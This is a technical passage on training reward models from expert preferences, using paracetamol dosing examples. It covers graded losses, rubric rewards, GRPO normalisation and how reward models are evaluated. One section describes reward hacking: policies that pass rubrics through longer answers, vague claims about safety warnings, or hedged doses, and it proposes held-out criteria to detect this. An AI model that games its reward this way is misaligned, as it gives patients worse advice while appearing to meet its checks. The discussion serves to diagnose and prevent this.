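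The trainer could also collect better pairs, such as a short answer with the warning and a long answer without it. If physicians prefer the short one, length can't be the reason. But someone has to suspect that length matters before building that pair, and the pair would be unnecessary if a physician had marked "missing warning" on the original answer.

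## Reward models that keep the distinctions

Suppose a physician picks the better of two answers and also marks it "much better". The mark can affect the policy only if the loss uses it and the training algorithm passes the resulting scores on. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to reduce graded comparisons to a chosen and a rejected answer before training starts, which discards the mark.

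### Losses for graded comparisons

Let $d$ be the reward model's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is $-\log\sigma(d)$, and the size of its slope, $1-\sigma(d)$, is how strongly each record pushes the two scores apart. If the chosen answer already leads by 2 points, that push is 0.12, whatever grade the physician gave.

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) introduced the *margin* loss, which subtracts a number $m$ that depends on the grade:

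$$-\log\sigma(d-m)$$

One version set $m$ to 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for closer pairs. At a gap of 2 and a margin of 3, the push is $1-\sigma(-1) = 0.73$, about six times the push without a margin. To use this loss, the trainer has to know in advance how many points of reward each grade is worth.

The *scaled* loss comes from Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, earlier work by the NVIDIA group that later collected the critiques and edits in HelpSteer3. It multiplies the ordinary loss by the grade:

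$$-m\log\sigma(d)$$

This has the same effect as putting $m$ copies of the pair in the training data. It assumes that a "much better" pair should count three times as much as a "slightly better" one.

The *soft-label* loss turns the grade into a probability $p$ that a judge would choose the answer:

$$-p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$$

The loss pushes the gap between the scores towards $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 2.94 points for a target of 95% and 1.10 points for 75%. If the gap is already larger, the loss shrinks it. It therefore treats a small difference in quality as an uncertain one. The section on calibration describes how the same mistake taught a policy to misspell "paracetamol".

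Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that none of these losses comes from a model of how people assign grades, and that someone has to choose the numbers by hand. They propose *ordinal regression*, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. Each grade covers an interval of the gap $d$, and the boundaries between intervals, $\zeta_k$, are learned together with the reward model. The probability that an expert gives grade $k$ to the better answer is

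$$\sigma(\zeta_{k+1}-d) - \sigma(\zeta_k-d)$$

and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the grade that the expert actually gave. The method still assumes logistic noise and one set of boundaries for all experts and prompts.

Suppose training puts "slightly better" between 0.5 and 1.5 points, "better" between 1.5 and 3, and "much better" above 3. At a gap of 2, the model then predicts "slightly better" 20% of the time, "better" 35% and "much better" 27%. The remaining 18% covers ties and preferences for the other answer. Here is the push from each loss at that same gap, where a negative number means that the loss pulls the scores together:

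| Loss | "Slightly better" | "Better" | "Much better" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Margin (1, 2, 3) | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Scaled (1, 2, 3) | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Soft label (75%, 85%, 95%) | −0.13 | −0.03 | 0.07 |
| Ordinal, with the boundaries above | −0.44 | 0.11 | 0.73 |

For the top grade, the ordinal loss is exactly a margin loss whose margin is the highest boundary. The two differ at lower grades. For a "slightly better" pair, the margin loss keeps widening the gap without limit, while the ordinal loss is minimized at a gap of 1 point, the middle of the interval.

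The scaled loss doesn't make the final scores reflect how serious an error was, a limitation the table doesn't show. Ordinary training gives a misspelling and an overdose the same score gap if physicians reject both equally often. Counting every overdose record three times doesn't widen its gap, because the share of physicians who choose each answer stays the same. Scaling does give serious pairs more weight in training, which helps if the reward model can't fit every pair well.

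### Small gains from the grades

*Llama 2* compared reward models with and without margins. Small margins raised average accuracy at picking the preferred answer from 62.5% to 63.0%. Large margins raised accuracy on "significantly better" pairs from 79.1% to 80.7% but slightly lowered it on the closest pairs. Margins also pushed the scores into a high group and a low group, which made them look more like binary labels even though the margins were meant to convey degrees of preference. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta dropped the margin from its next model because the improvement diminished as the data grew.

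Wang and colleagues found a clearer benefit from scaling when they trained a 70-billion-parameter reward model on about 6,800 graded pairs. On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs with known better answers, the model trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7, while those trained with the ordinary and margin losses both scored 91.5. But when they applied the same three approaches to training a policy by direct preference optimization, the Arena Hard scores were 52.9 for scaled, 52.8 for ordinary and 52.6 for margin. Each score had an error of nearly 3 points either way, so any benefit from the grades was too small to detect in the policy.

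Before applying any of these losses, the researchers removed pairs on which annotators disagreed widely and pairs whose average grade was a tie, to get cleaner data. This raised agreement (a weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect) from 0.49 to 0.88, but it also removed the cases that would have shown the annotators' doubts.

Afsharrad and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, two sets of graded preferences and two benchmarks. These are the averages of their results over the six combinations of model and data:

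| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Scaled | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Soft label | 73.8% | 59.9% |
| Ordinal, symmetric boundaries | 78.5% | 63.8% |
| Ordinal, separate boundaries for each direction | 75.1% | 60.1% |
| Ordinal, penalty for every boundary crossed | 75.3% | 60.7% |

"Symmetric" means that the boundary for "A is much better" mirrors the one for "B is much better". This version had the best average in 7 of the 12 comparisons. The other two ordinal versions did no better than a hand-picked margin, so the advantage comes more from one particular loss than from learning the boundaries.

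Each result comes from a single training run, and another of their experiments suggests how much such runs vary. They corrupted a growing share of the training labels by moving each one up or down a grade at random. The RewardBench average went from 84.3% with clean labels to 82.8%, 82.9%, 80.8% and finally 84.6%, when they had moved every label. Many differences between losses are no larger than these changes. The researchers reasonably present the result as robustness to noise, but it also shows that a reward model can rank answers just as well after losing much of the detail in its grades, so ranking accuracy is a poor test of whether the model has kept that detail.

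Predicting the grade itself is a better test. On 448 test pairs, the symmetric model predicted the exact grade, out of seven, 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. For comparison, the researchers fitted grade boundaries to the scores of models already trained with the other losses, and the best of these came within one grade only 48.7% of the time. By Wang and colleagues' figures, about 22% of all pairs in this dataset are ties and another 33% are "slightly better" one way or the other, so always guessing a tie would come within one grade about 55% of the time. The symmetric model beats that guess by a useful margin, but the others fall short of it, so they had evidently not kept the grades in any recoverable form.

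Afsharrad and colleagues also report that when the ordinal model ranked a pair wrongly, it was off by 0.5 points on average, compared with 3.8 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. This comparison is less impressive than it looks, because their method includes a penalty that limits the growth of the boundaries and, with them, the scores. A model with smaller scores will make smaller errors in points. Dividing each error by the model's typical score gap would have been fairer. The number of wrong rankings, which fell from 433 to 282, doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

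### One output for each attribute

All these losses train a single score. A reward model can also have several outputs, so that a wrong dose lowers one number and clumsy wording lowers another. Fine-Grained RLHF separates the scores by using a different model for each error type. Wang and colleagues use one network, whose last layer outputs five numbers: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Annotators rated each answer on these attributes, and the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings.

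These outputs have a fixed meaning. A helpfulness of 4 means perfectly helpful and 0 means not helpful, so a trainer can throw out every answer below 3. Bradley-Terry scores don't allow a fixed cutoff like this. The group's best Bradley-Terry model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65 on RewardBench, and a score of −5 means little without the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

The two kinds of training also worked well together. When annotators directly compared answers with equal helpfulness ratings, they consistently preferred one answer in nearly half of the pairs, so the comparisons captured differences that the ratings did not. A model trained first on the helpfulness ratings and then on scaled comparisons scored 93.7 on RewardBench, against 93.0 for a model trained on the helpfulness ratings alone and 92.4 for one trained to predict all five attributes.

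Reinforcement learning usually needs a single number as its reward, so the ratings are typically combined in a weighted sum. Suppose a reward model for medical answers rates the dose, completeness and clarity from 0 to 4, with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. A complete, clear answer with a tenfold overdose gets 0, 4 and 4, for a total of 2. An answer with the right dose but no warnings and confusing prose gets 4, 0 and 0, which is also 2. The separate ratings show that the faults are different, but the sum loses that information, and the policy receives the same reward for both answers even though the overdose could injure a patient.

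*Llama 2* describes a reward that switches between two scores instead of adding them. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, with scores from 0 to 1. The policy received the safety score if the prompt was tagged as one that might provoke an unsafe answer, or if the safety score was under 0.15. Otherwise it received the helpfulness score. When the safety score is used, helpfulness can't make up for a safety failure, but the 0.15 threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe answers on Meta's test set. One answer that explained how to set up a Ponzi scheme scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness, so it would have received 0.98 if the prompt hadn't been tagged.

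Other designs described in earlier sections keep their outputs separate for longer. Safe RLHF raises the helpfulness score while keeping the harm score under a limit, and distributional preference learning uses a second output to represent the spread of judges' opinions.

### Writing a critique before the score

A reward model can also be a language model that explains its judgement in words. This ought to preserve the most distinctions, since one sentence can state the category, the size and the fix. Wang and colleagues tested the idea with preferences that annotators had explained in writing. They trained a model to read two answers, write a justification and then name the better one.

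It scored 88.1 on RewardBench. The same model trained to name the winner without justification scored 90.0, and the scaled Bradley-Terry model scored 92.7. The researchers suspect that comparing two answers in text is harder than scoring each one separately. They add that the dataset was small and general, and that more structured explanations might work better. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert still finds that generative reward models tend to trail ordinary ones on reward-model tests.

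Writing a justification also takes more compute, at up to hundreds of tokens per judgement where a scoring model needs the equivalent of one. But a physician can read the justification and see that the model rejected an answer for its length rather than its dose. The policy receives only the final verdict unless the trainer also trains on the text, as the methods in the section on direction do.

### Rubrics as rewards

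A rubric puts the structure in before the judging starts. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned the kind of rubric used in HealthBench into a training signal. For each prompt, a language model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. A judge model then checked the policy's answers, and the reward was

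$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the weight: 1.0 for Essential, 0.9 for Pitfall, 0.7 for Important and 0.3 for Optional. Pitfalls have positive wording, such as "avoids recommending more than the daily maximum", so an answer earns the points by staying clear of the error.

A paracetamol rubric might have one criterion of each kind: the 300 mg dose (Essential), no recommendation above the daily maximum (Pitfall), the four-dose warning (Important) and the advice to count every product (Optional). The weights add up to 2.9. Answer A, which contains the overdose, meets only the last two criteria and scores 1.0 / 2.9 = 0.34. Answer C, which omits the warning, meets only the first two and scores 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66. The order is right, but the largest weight is only 3.3 times the smallest, an even narrower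 range than HealthBench's tenfold one.

In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric, with its labels, and gives one score from 1 to 10. This "implicit" version did best overall. In relative terms, it beat a judge that scored answers without a rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "contains correct information", did worse than criteria written for each prompt.

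A smaller experiment on 3,500 HealthBench prompts shows where the gain came from:

| Training signal | Score on 1,000 held-out prompts |
| --- | --- |
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer to compare against | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
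| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a reference answer accounts for most of the improvement, and breaking that answer into criteria adds about 4 points. The weakest rubric method and the reference answer score 32.0 and 31.7, a small gap, though Gunjal and colleagues claim that the rubric method clearly wins. Rubrics written by physicians did no better than a model's, so using the model's could save money, but this leaves open what the physicians' point values contributed. Explicit weights did worse than letting the judge form an overall impression, so the experiment doesn't support fine-grained weights in particular.

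Another problem with the medical results is that GPT-4o-mini judged the answers both in training and in the main evaluation, so a policy that had learned its quirks would have scored well. The multiple-choice result doesn't have this problem, but it is much smaller.

Some work in 2026 combines rubrics with rewards that a program can check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a study that used checkable rewards for closed questions and rubric rewards for open ones, and got better results than with either alone. Another study in the survey used rubrics to penalise spurious steps in mathematics, which a reward for the right answer would not have penalised. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) bring feedback from subject experts into the training of AI agents in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable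 Domains*.

A policy trained on a rubric tends to learn easy ways to meet the criteria. The best-documented shortcut is writing longer answers, which is why HealthBench Professional deducts points for length, but the formula above has no such deduction.

The paracetamol rubric has other weaknesses. An answer that says "300 mg, although some sources give 3,000 mg" contains the right dose, and a lenient judge might tick both that criterion and the pitfall. A judge might also give credit to an answer that only claims it "includes all the important safety warnings". Such a claim is less likely to satisfy a specific criterion, such as "says to give no more than four doses in 24 hours", than a vague one, such as "mentions safety".

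A trainer can check for gaming by keeping some criteria out of the reward. If the policy's score on the training criteria rises from 60% to 90% while its score on the criteria left out stays at 60%, the policy has learned to pass the rubric without giving better advice.

### How the policy step can erase the difference

Suppose the reward model scores every answer correctly. On a dosing prompt, it gives 100 to the correct dose and 0 to a tenfold overdose. On another prompt, it gives 0.2 to "paracetamol" and 0 to the misspelling "paracetmol". The trainer then uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), as Gunjal and colleagues did with their rubrics.

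Within each group of answers to one prompt, GRPO converts every reward $r_i$ into an *advantage*, which sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that answer:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

With one good and one bad answer to the dosing prompt, the mean and standard deviation are both 50, so the advantages are +1 and −1. On the spelling prompt, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.1, so the advantages are again +1 and −1. The policy gets the same push from both prompts, even though the overdose was 500 times as bad as the spelling mistake.

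Subtracting the mean is harmless here, because only the differences between Bradley-Terry scores are meaningful. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the absolute size of those differences but keeps their relative sizes within a group. For example, if a perfect answer, one with a misspelling and one with an overdose score 100, 99.8 and 0 on the same prompt, their advantages are 0.71, 0.70 and −1.41. GRPO therefore loses the comparison of gap sizes between prompts, which Whitfill and Slocum argue better-or-worse labels also lose.

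A faulty answer's advantage depends on how rare the error is, not how severe it is. If only 1 of 16 answers contains an error, that answer's advantage is −3.87, whether the error is an overdose or a typo. If half of the 16 contain the error, each faulty answer gets −1.

The division is easy to remove, and Dr. GRPO, a variant from 2025, does so. An older method, REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline, subtracts the average reward of the *other* answers in the group and doesn't divide. With two answers, its advantages are +100 and −100 on the dosing prompt and +0.2 and −0.2 on the spelling prompt. Wang and colleagues trained a policy this way with four answers per prompt, and it scored 85.0 on Arena Hard, up from 55.7 for the starting model. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that estimates the average with a second network, reached 58.6 with the same reward model. A method without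 the division can therefore work very well, but this result doesn't establish that leaving out the division helped, because the comparison wasn't with GRPO and the researchers credit the better estimate of the average.

If rewards aren't divided by each prompt's spread, a few prompts with huge gaps can dominate an update, and the policy may never learn to spell. One compromise is to divide by the spread over a whole batch of prompts. In the example, this turns the four rewards into about ±1.41 on the dosing prompt and ±0.003 on the spelling prompt, which preserves the ratio of 500 and keeps the overall scale manageable. The spelling error still has almost no effect on the update, which is consistent with its low stakes.

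Dividing also does little harm if the reward model already gave the typo and the overdose the same gap. But a trainer who has paid for severity grades should check what the algorithm does with them.

Rejection sampling discards more information about the scores than GRPO does. The trainer samples many answers to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest score, and fine-tunes the policy to imitate it. This uses only which answer scored highest, so even the relative sizes of the score differences within a prompt are lost. *Llama 2* used only rejection sampling in the early rounds of its training and added PPO in the later ones.

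### Testing whether a reward model kept the difference

Most benchmarks for reward models measure pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. A model can score 100% by rating every better answer just 0.01 points higher. Pairwise accuracy can therefore miss large changes in the scores, as an experiment in *Llama 2* shows. Meta added a term to the loss that pushed unsafe answers below a threshold. Pairwise accuracy on safety data rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%, but the share of unsafe answers below the threshold rose from 73.0% to 90.4%.

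A trainer can test for magnitude by creating errors of increasing size, for example by changing only the dose in a good answer about paracetamol to 330, 600 and 3,000 mg. The score should fall at each step, and the 3,000 mg version should score far below the others. A version that only misspells the drug as "paracetmol" tests for stakes, because its score should fall less than that of any version with a dangerous dose. Gunjal and colleagues built about 3,000 similar pairs by making controlled edits to answers that practitioners had approved, but used them only to measure accuracy.

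With human grades, the trainer can check that the reward model's average score rises with the grade. *Llama 2* did this with three annotators' ratings on a scale of 1 to 7 and found that the scores agreed well with the ratings. Predicting the grade of each pair, as Afsharrad and colleagues did, is a stricter test, because average scores can rise with the grade even when individual scores vary widely.

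Calibration needs several judgements per pair. When two answers' scores differ by about 2, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that experts will choose the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time. If they choose it only 70% of the time, the model's gaps are too wide. A gap of 10 implies that fewer than 1 expert in 20,000 would disagree, which is hard to believe when people disagree on these judgements so often.

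A single score can't always pass both tests. If physicians reject the typo and the overdose equally often, a calibrated model must give both the same score gap, so the gap can't show that the overdose matters far more. A model can pass both tests if it has one output for the chance that an expert prefers an answer and another for how much the difference matters.

To test the reward model, the trainer can ask physicians which of two errors from different prompts they would fix first. The model passes if the gap between its scores for the faulty answer and the correction is larger for that error.

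Lambert lists 19 benchmarks newer than RewardBench, including tests for step-by-step reasoning, for AI agents and for the effect of typos. RM-Bench, which Afsharrad and colleagues used, checks whether style outweighs substance. This matters because a severity grade doesn't help much if the reward model associates it with formatting. In the easy pairs, the correct answer has the more polished style, and in the hard pairs, the wrong answer does. The team's symmetric ordinal models got 80% to 88% of the easy pairs right but only 29% to 49% of the hard ones, so all of them did worse than chance when style and substance conflicted.

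### Which measures predict a better policy

*Llama 2* took the common view that, other things being equal, a more accurate reward model leads directly to a better policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that accuracy isn't enough. The other quantity they study is *reward variance*, which measures how far apart the reward model puts the answers that the policy is likely to write:

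$$\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

Suppose the policy gives the right dose half the time and an overdose the other half. One reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.50 and ranks every other possible answer correctly too. Another scores them 1 and −1 but misranks thousands of garbled answers that the policy never writes. The first model is more accurate, but its reward variance is only 0.000025, compared with 1 for the second. Training follows the slope of the average reward, which is almost flat when the variance is that small.

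Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. In the example, the variance differs by a factor of 40,000, so this minimum time differs by a factor of about 34. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong, if the latter separates the answers that matter. The best reward model therefore depends on the policy, since the same scores can separate one policy's likely answers but not another's.

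Some of these proofs cover only a simplified policy with an independent setting for each answer. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory, and in some, a substitute reward with higher variance trained a better policy than the true reward. The researchers also report that the results carry over to GRPO. This is a little surprising, because GRPO's division cancels out uniformly small gaps. But the division can't help when every answer in the group gets the same score, and low variance makes such groups more common.

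Variance affects how fast a policy learns, but it doesn't ensure that the policy learns the right thing. A trainer could also raise variance by multiplying all the scores by 10, so Razin and colleagues put reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Even on a common scale, a model could get high variance from large score gaps for spelling errors and tiny ones for dose errors. It would then quickly train a policy that spells "paracetamol" correctly but gets the dose wrong.

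A measure for expert feedback would therefore have to account for which differences between answers produce the variance in reward. The trainer could sample answers from the current policy, have physicians grade the severity of each fault, and calculate how closely the gaps between the reward model's scores follow those grades. The sample has to come from the current policy because a reward model that distinguishes between an earlier policy's errors may give nearly equal scores to the current policy's errors.
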